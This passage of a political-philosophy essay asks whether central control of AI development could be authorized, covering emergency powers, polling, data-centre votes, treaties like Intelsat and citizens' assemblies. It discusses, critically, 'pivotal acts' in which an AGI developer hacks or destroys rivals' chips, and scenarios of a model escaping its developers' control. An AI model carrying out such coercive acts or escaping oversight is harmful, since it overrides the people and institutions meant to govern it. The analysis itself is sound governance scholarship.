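The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". If the president can decide alone that AI is an emergency, and the emergency gives him control of AI, only his own judgement limits his power. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* argues that emergency provisions give leaders an incentive to invite crises. The study examines 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, covering every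 democratic state since 1816.

A president might bring about an AI crisis simply by not preventing it. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss a proposal by other philosophers to let AI accidents happen and then use them to win support for a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for a goal that may never be achieved and may prove unnecessary. An official who wanted a monopoly on AI could use the same tactic, and it would be hard to prove afterward that he had.

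American law already lets a president declare a national emergency alone, and Congress can end it only by passing a law that he may veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the measure.

### What emergencies have done to democracies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. A country with a 4% chance of eroding in a normal year (an invented figure) would have about a 7% chance in an emergency. Erosion here means any decline in a country's democratic features, so most of these cases were far less serious than lasting autocracy.

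The size of the effect is uncertain. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the first edition of the same study, put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments declare emergencies in response to trouble such as an insurgency or a failed coup, which may damage democracy by itself. A leader who wants more power is also more likely to declare an emergency. The first edition compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a sick democracy and can also make it worse.

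Written rules only partly restrain governments. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unconstitutional. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule gives governments more ways to break it.

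COVID-19 was a better comparison because so many countries faced the same shock at once. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) note in *This time is different?* that more governments declared emergencies at the same time than ever before. In January 2021, Calcea reported in *How democracy could become one of the pandemic's lasting victims* on research suggesting that the world had become more autocratic since the pandemic began. Hungary's parliament had let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with almost no limits, and police in Kenya enforced curfews so violently that people reportedly died.

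Almost every country had the pandemic, though, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Hungary is also a poor example of a pandemic destroying a healthy democracy. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a comparison of several countries for the Israel Democracy Institute, dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010, ten years before COVID-19. It also describes how India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree, so a government can get much of the effect of an emergency without declaring one.

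Many democracies used emergency powers in 2020 and later gave them up. In Portugal, the president could renew the emergency only for 15 days at a time and with parliament's approval, and he let it lapse in April 2021. The defender can fairly say that emergencies don't usually end in dictatorship. But every government in these studies still needed police officers, civil servants and voters, and Portugal's parliament could have refused an extension. A leader who controlled superintelligence might not need any of them, so the figures may well understate the danger of an emergency that gives somebody that control.

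### Approval afterwards

The president might also act first and ask Congress to approve it afterward, and he could cite Abraham Lincoln. After Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called up the militia, blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and let his generals hold people without bringing them before a judge. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, and the chief justice, Roger Taney, held that only Congress could suspend detainees' right to a hearing.

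When Congress met on 4 July, Lincoln told it that he had taken his measures, "whether strictly legal or not", out of public necessity, trusting it to ratify them. In August Congress approved his orders about the army and navy as if it had authorized them beforehand. It didn't pass a law on detention without a hearing until 1863.

This is the best precedent the president has, but it is a mixed one. Lincoln chose when to summon Congress, and critics have asked why he waited nearly 12 weeks, until July. Members from the seceded states had left, and a Congress that refused would have had to send an army home in the middle of a rebellion. Still, members could have refused. They controlled the money, and they showed their independence by approving Lincoln's military orders but not the detentions. Voters could punish him too. In August 1864 he expected to lose the coming election and wrote a private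 note promising to cooperate with his successor.

Private law treats late approval in a similar way. If an agent signs a contract without permission and his employer later accepts it, the acceptance generally counts only if the employer knew the important facts and was free to refuse. A Congress that approved an AGI project six months after the president began it could meet both requirements, provided it could see the evidence and still cut off the project's chips and electricity. Approval five years later, from a legislature that relied on the project for its defence and much of its information, would be very weak evidence of consent.

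Members also need to be able to undo what they reject. Lincoln's volunteers could go home, but if the project had already trained a dangerous model, a vote against it wouldn't remove the knowledge of how to train another. So asking for approval later is a decent policy for reversible acts, such as halting a training run, but a poor one for creating a superintelligence.

### Critch's argument against pivotal acts

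Some people in AI safety argue that the first company to build safe AGI should use it, without going through the government, to shut down every other AGI project by hacking competitors, destroying their chips or threatening them. They call this a pivotal act. Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, says he had heard the argument from dozens of people and that at least a dozen were serious.

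Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the leading company must therefore attack the other projects. A company on the way to AGI will develop surprising capabilities, and can show them to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger, so that regulators can act with wider support. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that the company has to do everything itself.

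Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Other institutions would stop trusting the company, and its own staff would start to suspect one another. Competitors would learn of the plan from people who left, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder. If the company got a powerful system, people who had waited years for that moment would feel pressure to use it quickly. Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI companies shouldn't be the ones to build that capability.

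One commenter answered that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts have considered the United Nations but think it won't listen. Another suspected that these people also expect a pivotal act to fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work. A third asked why the leading project would need to shut anyone down when it could use safe AI to strengthen everyone's defences.

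The reply about pessimism is a good one, because Critch shows that a company has options other than force but not that they will work. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions together achieve what a single pivotal act would. According to one commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's own example of such a process also includes steps outside the range of policies people now take seriously.

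Nearly all of this concerns consequences, so most of it might not apply to a company with loyal staff and a secret plan. Critch's exchange with a commenter comes closer to the question of authority. Critch had originally written of "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and the commenter complained that people use the word to blur different objections, such as that something is unsafe or that an official hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the wording to "a broader base of consensual actors". The commenter was right about loose uses of the word, but Critch's new phrase still refers to the agreement of the people affected, which a successful pivotal act would lack. A company would be in a worse position than the president here, since nobody has elected it.

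### What the strongest case would still permit

Suppose inspectors find good evidence that a model in training is about to escape its developers' control. The president may order the company to stop, and cut off its electricity if it refuses. Hardly anyone would want him to wait for a vote. Locke's fire example, Walzer's conditions and the Siracusa Principles all support acting at once, and everyone can still decide differently next month.

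He could extend the order to every developer for a few weeks and put guards on the model weights. He should publish his reasons and tell Congress the same day, and the order should lapse unless Congress renews it. South Africa's constitution has a useful version of this rule. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs a 60% majority.

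The order should also bind the government. If it stopped the companies from training while a federal laboratory continued, it would in effect give the president central control.

The hardest case is one in which a halt can't work. Suppose a foreign project is weeks from building a system nobody can control, its government won't listen, and the president can stop it only by building AGI first. Suppose also that the chance of takeover is 90% if he does nothing and 20% if he goes ahead. If these figures were right, it would be hard to tell him to respect everyone's standing when they would probably die as a result. In the worked example, though, central control cuts the risk only from 10% to 6%.

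You can accept the legitimacy objection and agree that he should act, but still deny that acting gives him a right to rule. Walzer would say that he has dirty hands, because he did the right thing but is still guilty of a wrong. He would owe the public a full account, and he would have to give up control of the system as soon as the foreign project stopped. He could make a promise to do so believable only by arranging it beforehand, for example by giving Congress and other governments the means to switch the system off.

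He would also have to show someone else the evidence for the 90% estimate. Intelligence agencies can be wrong about foreign weapons, as they were about Iraq in 2003, and the president would be asking people to trust an estimate that gave him more power than anyone has ever had. If he had weeks to build an AGI, he would also have time to brief the leaders of both parties.

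## What do people say when they are asked?

A president who has time to brief the leaders of both parties also has time to find out what the public thinks. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 Americans had already told the pollster YouGov that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

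A longer survey shows more clearly what the opponents want. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" and the dispute about it. 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 16% wanted development to continue through normal business or as fast as possible.

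The survey combines the first two groups and reports that 64% are "not bought in", but the two groups might react quite differently to central control. The 30% would presumably reject any project that aimed at superintelligence. The 34% might accept a project that had proved its system safe, but the project in the worked example couldn't prove this, because it leaves a 6% chance of AI takeover.

### How much the wording matters

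The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls Americans about AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 63% preferred a ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards.

Other pollsters got results between these two or slightly above them. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico on 13 to 15 September, 48% supported pausing development and 31% opposed it, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Also in September, Data for Progress, a left-leaning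 pollster, asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with it.

| Survey in 2026 | What people were choosing between | Share who chose to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for Progress, September | Supporting or opposing a pause and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
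| Politico, September | A pause, or continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Four options on pace | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |

Some of the variation is real, because the surveys covered different people and different proposals. But the 42-point gap within the AI Policy Institute's survey is ten times its stated margin of error of 4.2 points. That margin accounts only for chance in who answers, and it strictly requires a random sample, whereas the institute used panels that people sign up for.

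Many respondents have probably never thought about the question before. George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Something similar may explain why 23% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll called the possible extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few people do hold that view, but I suspect more were confused by the double negative.

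People can also believe the danger is real without giving it much thought. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

It is hard to say what people would think if they knew more. Bryson Gillette tested its 2025 respondents on 16 things that AI can or can't do, and 72% of high scorers were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The firm counted "yes" as correct, and someone who distrusts AI is more likely to say yes. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development.

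### Who should be in charge?

A voter who opposes companies building superintelligence may want the government or an international body to build it, or may want nobody to. The Future of Life Institute's poll came close to asking about standing, because it asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The three most popular answers were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. No international scientific organization has the power to make such a decision, so respondents may simply have picked the kinds of organizations they trusted.

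Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In its next survey, in June and July, the figure was 68%. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards. These results show support for regulating several developers, which is closer to the licensing option than to central control. Coordinating standards with allies is also very different from building AGI with them.

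People are less enthusiastic about handing the companies over to the government. On 25 February 2026, 1,976 adults were surveyed about a dispute over what the military could do with Anthropic's AI. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 35% supported it. ITIF is a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. The question concerned surveillance and weapons, and people might be more willing to use such laws to prevent a takeover. Still, of these polls, this one is the closest to the president's plan to use the Defense Production Act.

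Central control would combine AI companies and the government, and many people distrust both. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother* (2026) reports that 52% of voters see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% say the reverse.

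The best evidence of support for public control comes from a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. But public ownership differs from central control, and people may want a share of the profits without wanting the government to run the research.

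Some voters also seem willing to give up more than central control would require. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, polled 1,496 likely voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The poll asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy. Of those polled, 41% said yes (Washington Times, 2025) and 49% were opposed (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025). The question mentioned no danger, so the 41% may be too high. But if the figure is even roughly right, a majority might one day vote to give up self-government, and the objection can't rely on voters always refusing.

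### Would people accept the trade?

None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a higher chance of dictatorship in return for a lower chance of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked about the two dangers separately, and 66% said the chance that AI would become impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 65% said the same of power concentrating in whoever created it.

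Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans who use AI to do harm include terrorists and hackers as well as dictators, and a single project might keep the technology away from terrorists, so the result doesn't clearly count against central control. Being more worried about one danger also doesn't settle whether someone would accept more of it to reduce the other, because that depends on how much each risk changes.

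A pollster could use the figures from the worked example to ask whether people would accept a rise in the chance of lasting dictatorship from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100 if it cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 in 100 to 6 in 100. The same trade would sound much worse if the pollster said that the risk of dictatorship more than doubles while the risk of losing control falls by less than half. Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment suggests that many people would change their answer, so a careful pollster would try several wordings and check whether the majority view stayed the same.

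People would also want to know who would be in charge. Many Americans might accept centralized AI control for the sake of safety under a president they had voted for and refuse it under his successor, though the project could outlast both presidencies.

### Opinion outside the United States

People in countries that a leading project would probably exclude, such as Russia, have even more reason to say what they think. The polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults in Russia online from 3 to 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that more than 60% thought them justified, but its figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Another 31% thought them exaggerated.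 Among people over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30.

So a majority of Russians seem to agree that AI takeover is a real danger. That doesn't mean they would want an American project to protect them from it, since they might prefer a treaty or a Russian project.

Pew Research Center came closer to that question in spring 2025, when it asked people in 25 countries, including Kenya, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the typical country, about half trusted the European Union, a little over a third trusted the United States and roughly a quarter trusted China. A Kenyan who trusts the United States to regulate AI might still object to being ruled by its AI project, but Pew didn't ask about that.

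### The votes on data centres

Americans have also held binding votes on the data centres that AI needs. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* for the election tracker Ballotpedia, counted 47 local measures by 13 November, 46 of which ended in limits on data centres. On 3 November alone, voters in ten states decided 41 measures and favoured limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Landes cites a lower figure of 33 restrictive measures, which matches an early tally of "at least 33" in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, even though a campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

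These results are still weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Many measures capped a data centre's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. Others required public hearings, according to NPR's *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026). A voter who opposes a data centre in her town may be happy for the company to build it in the next county, where it could train the same model. The votes also took place in towns where people were already arguing about data centres, and nearly half of them were in Ohio, so the voters weren't a representative sample of the country.

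The one exception doesn't prove much either. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, rejected a measure by 325 to 105. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large projects, and the mayor denies that it was a simple referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The resident who led the campaign for the measure blamed the town's ballot wording, saying "even I would've voted no" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*).

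Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that hostility to data centres and fear of extinction are separate kinds of opposition to AI. That is probably mostly right, but the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests some overlap. In the poll, 57% would ban data centres locally if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% would do so if the centre's AI systems had to meet safety and transparency rules and there was help for workers. Some of the opposition therefore seems to be about AI itself, or at least about jobs.

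### Why an opinion authorizes nobody

A patient might say in a survey that she would have an operation if her doctor recommended it, but no surgeon could operate on her based on that answer. She was describing what she would probably want, knowing that nothing would happen as a result. Likewise, a voter does not consent to a central AI project by telling a pollster that she would support one.

The data-centre votes were different because they took effect. Every registered voter in the town could take part, and both sides had a chance to campaign. In more than half of the contests, citizens had put the question on the ballot themselves, whereas a pollster or its sponsor chooses what a poll asks. Bryson Gillette's 1,000 respondents had no right to decide for everyone else, whatever the result, so the 58% who opposed superintelligence can't forbid the companies to do anything without Congress.

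Polls are useful for checking a politician's claim that the public supports him. One survey didn't ask about central control of AI, but support for a ban on more powerful AI varied so much within it that a president could hardly be sure of winning a vote on central control.

Voters can also reverse a decision made in a real vote, as long as it leaves them the means to do so. On 8 December the town of Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a 180-day pause in building new or larger data centres. If the pause passes and turns out to be a mistake, it will expire anyway.

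## What would count as broad authorization, and how could it be obtained?

The voters of Hollis can decide about data centres in Hollis because most of the people who would live beside them have a vote. Nobody has held a comparable vote on central control of AI, and there is no agreed standard for what one would require. The arguments so far suggest five conditions.

1. The people affected take part, directly or through representatives they chose. Otherwise one group accepts a danger on another's behalf.
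2. They know what they are deciding. Most of the legislators who funded the atomic bomb had no idea what they were paying for, so their votes tell us little about whether they wanted one.
3. They can refuse, and a refusal would change what happens. Juda's agreement to leave Bikini proved very little, because the US Navy already occupied the islands.
4. They grant stated powers for a stated time and can take them back. The farmer has reason to accept losing a vote if she can campaign to reverse it.
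5. The decision comes in time, meaning before the dangerous system arrives and before the project is strong enough to ignore the answer.

These conditions conflict because including more people and telling them more both take time. Some need to be met only in part. We treat election results as binding even though no electorate is fully informed and turnout is never complete. But a vote in which nobody was free to refuse gives no authority. A patient can validly agree to an amputation, which cannot be undone, but a majority has a weaker claim to make irreversible decisions for other people.

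Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the more serious a question is, the closer the vote should be to unanimous, and that the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority may be. Central control of AI is serious and urgent, so his two rules conflict. One solution is to split the decision. An ordinary majority could order a temporary halt, which is urgent and easy to undo, while establishing a monopoly would require a much larger majority.

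### A law passed by a large majority

Congress could pass a law that authorizes a central project and sets its limits. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill, so one party can rarely pass such a law alone. To secure broader support, congressional leaders could promise not to proceed without two-thirds of each chamber. The law should also lapse unless Congress renews it, because a president could veto a repeal.

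A large majority doesn't make up for haste. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible, by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The resolution had no expiry date, and presidents relied on it for more than twenty years, even against groups that did not exist when it passed. Barbara Lee, who cast the only no vote, had warned against an open-ended war. Congress acted in time, and its members could have refused, but they gave away more power than most of them probably realized.

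### A constitutional amendment

Thirteen states are enough to block an amendment to the US Constitution, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. The fastest amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, took 100 days. Hardly anyone opposed it, but a contested amendment can take years or fail.

Amendments are also hard to undo. Prohibition began in 1920, and Americans could end it in 1933 only by passing another amendment. An amendment that gave an AGI project permanent powers would show wide agreement but would be very hard to withdraw. Americans would do better to pass one that limits the project, for instance by barring the government from running it without Congress's renewed consent.

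### A national referendum

A referendum lets voters decide on AI separately from issues like taxes and health care, which an ordinary election can't do. The US Constitution doesn't provide for national referendums, so Congress could probably hold only an advisory one.

The wording of the question matters greatly. In June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union without seeing any terms, and Parliament then argued for more than three years about what they had chosen. A vote on "central control" would raise the same problem unless voters could read the project's charter first.

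Irish voters did have a text when they rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, by 53% to 47%. The other governments offered guarantees on tax, military neutrality and abortion, and in October 2009 Ireland approved the treaty by 67% to 33%. Critics said the Irish had to keep voting until they gave the right answer, which is a fair worry, but the refusal did win concessions.

### A treaty that each country ratifies

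Only a treaty would give Kenya's parliament a say. Powerful countries can refuse one. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1920, when it fell seven votes short of two-thirds. But if a small country refuses, the project may go ahead without it.

Intelsat, which ran a worldwide system of communications satellites, is the best precedent for a treaty that gave one country control and later took some of it back. It started in August 1964, when eleven countries signed an interim agreement, according to the COMSAT History Project. The United States was well ahead in the technology and, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, got a quick agreement on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and all later members together could hold no more than 17%, so it kept its majority. But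 fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference to follow within three months. Any country could leave on three months' notice.

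The conference opened in February 1969, but delegates did not agree on a text until May 1971. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it, according to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). That was three years later than planned. The agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40% and, after a transition, ended the role of COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system.

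So a dominant country did give up its majority. But the United States still needed the other members, because satellites were useless without ground stations, which foreign governments had to build or permit. It also wanted developing countries to choose its system over a Soviet one. The interim agreement remained in force until the members replaced it, so the United States could have kept its advantage by stalling. The owner of a superintelligence could stall too, and would have much less reason to care what the other members thought.

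### Forethought's interim charter

Forethought based its draft charter for an international AGI project on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founding countries 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

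Companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the charter counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the requirement for the founders' separate approval could restrain it. The draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix leaves out that requirement.

The votes would also be fixed. Forethought argues that after AGI a country could grow its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take over any body that gave each person a vote. Giving each country one vote would be no better, since about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes could eventually become very disproportionate.

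They would be disproportionate for Kenya from the start. Based on its present population, Kenya would get about 0.06% of the shares from the reserved 10%, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Forethought concedes that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

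The charter would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, which would start the five years. Leaving the permanent arrangements so late is the weakest part of the charter, because by then the other members may have nothing left to bargain with. The founders would have some protection, because each could shut down the data centres with a switch and the encrypted model weights would be divided among them. However, these safeguards would need to work against the most capable AI in the world.

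A safer charter would require members to renegotiate before the project trained its most capable systems, and would stop training if they missed the deadline. Intelsat's rule instead kept the old terms in force, which favours members who prefer them. The ban on dangerous training elsewhere should outlast the project's monopoly, so that withdrawing the project's powers doesn't restart the race. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

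### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can act within days, because a resolution needs only nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism.

It is much weaker on the other conditions. The other 178 members of the UN have no vote, and the delegates usually negotiate in private. Power granted by the Council can also be hard to take back, because a resolution without an end date lasts until the Council passes another, which any permanent member can veto. The Council imposed broad sanctions on Iraq in August 1990. France and Russia wanted to ease them well before 2003, but American and British opposition kept most of them in place until that year. A resolution on AI would need an expiry date, so that anyone who wanted the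 power to continue would have to win a new vote.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually about 100, chosen by lot and balanced to match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. They have time to learn, and they don't need to win elections or please donors.

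Ireland has used citizens' assemblies more seriously than most countries. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014, and 79% of its members backed same-sex marriage. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved it. On the same day, voters rejected another of the convention's ideas, a lower minimum age for the president, by nearly three to one. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, and in April 2017, 64% of its voting members recommended allowing it without restriction as to the reason. In May 2018, about 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

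The next assembly proposed changes to what the constitution said about families and care. The government altered the wording, and in March 2024 voters rejected both amendments, with 68% against one and 74% against the other. The Irish assemblies prepared the questions, but the public decided whether to authorize the changes, and sometimes it refused.

Belgium has permanent citizens' assemblies. The parliament of its German-speaking region set up a citizens' council in 2019, and Brussels regularly brings together 45 citizens and 15 members of its regional parliament, according to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026). Elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the proposals. Most supporters who spoke to the magazine liked this arrangement because they wanted to strengthen the political system rather than dismantle it.

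An assembly of 100 people can't show by itself what the public thinks. Even a random group of that size could easily differ from the population by ten percentage points, and people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline. A vote of 55 to 45 for central control would therefore be weak evidence of majority support, while a vote of 85 to 15 would be much stronger evidence.

A worldwide assembly has an even harder job. The Global Assembly of 2021 chose about 100 people by a lottery weighted by population. That meant one seat for every 80 million people, so Kenya was not guaranteed one. Members spent nearly 70 hours online discussing the climate crisis, and *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) treats the assembly as an online pilot. They presented a declaration at the Glasgow climate conference that November, but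 no government had to respond, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organizers were setting up a standing global citizens' assembly, which would begin with climate. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants assemblies to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This would give the assemblies an official audience but no power over the result.

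### What people have been able to decide about AI

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, reports that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

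But nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more powerful AI at all, which was part of Lovely's complaint about the exercise. The company would have carried on even if all 1,000 had wanted it to stop. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles for its AI system, and Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote them with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

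*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving such a body more power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three sets of principles, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. The next council could amend or replace their choices, so the grant is limited in a way that Anthropic's exercise wasn't. But the council would still choose only how AI behaves, not who may build it.

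Landemore wants AI companies to ask the public wider questions through their chatbots, which reach about a billion people. They would ask what AI should do for people, "if anything", what it should never do, and who should govern it. The answers would produce an interim statement within months, which people around the world would revise through online discussions. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would then lead to a global assembly that could ratify or replace the text. If AI arrived sooner than expected, there would at least be a first draft.

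Landemore admits that the first version would have limited legitimacy, because it would depend on whoever uses chatbots and on models that don't reflect the world's range of values. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a good defence of a statement of principles, which people can revise, but it would be a poor defence of a monopoly on AGI, which later generations might be unable to correct. She doesn't claim that it would justify one, and she compares the authority of her global text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce.

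There is also a serious conflict of interest, because the companies' own models would ask the questions and summarize the answers. The third stage would reduce this problem, but it needs governments to fund it and commit to acting on the results.

### Landemore and Tang on the pace of development

In September 2026 Landemore wrote a second proposal with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that rival companies and governments are in a stag hunt, a situation game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare instead. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare.

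Suppose two countries each gain 4 from slowing down together, 3 from racing whatever the other does, and 0 from slowing down alone. Slowing down is then the better choice for a country only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who judge by thresholds the companies set, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as the witness.

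This depends on whether the parties prefer slowing down together. If a country thinks that a lead would be worth 5 when its rival slows down, racing is its better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness will change its mind. A country that expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance may well think this. Verification would also still need technical inspectors, and the assembly could only judge the evidence they brought.

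Even so, the proposal answers the legitimacy objection better than central control does, because an assembly needs much less authority to recommend a slower pace than to give someone a monopoly. Landemore and Tang say that slowing AI doesn't require a single world power.

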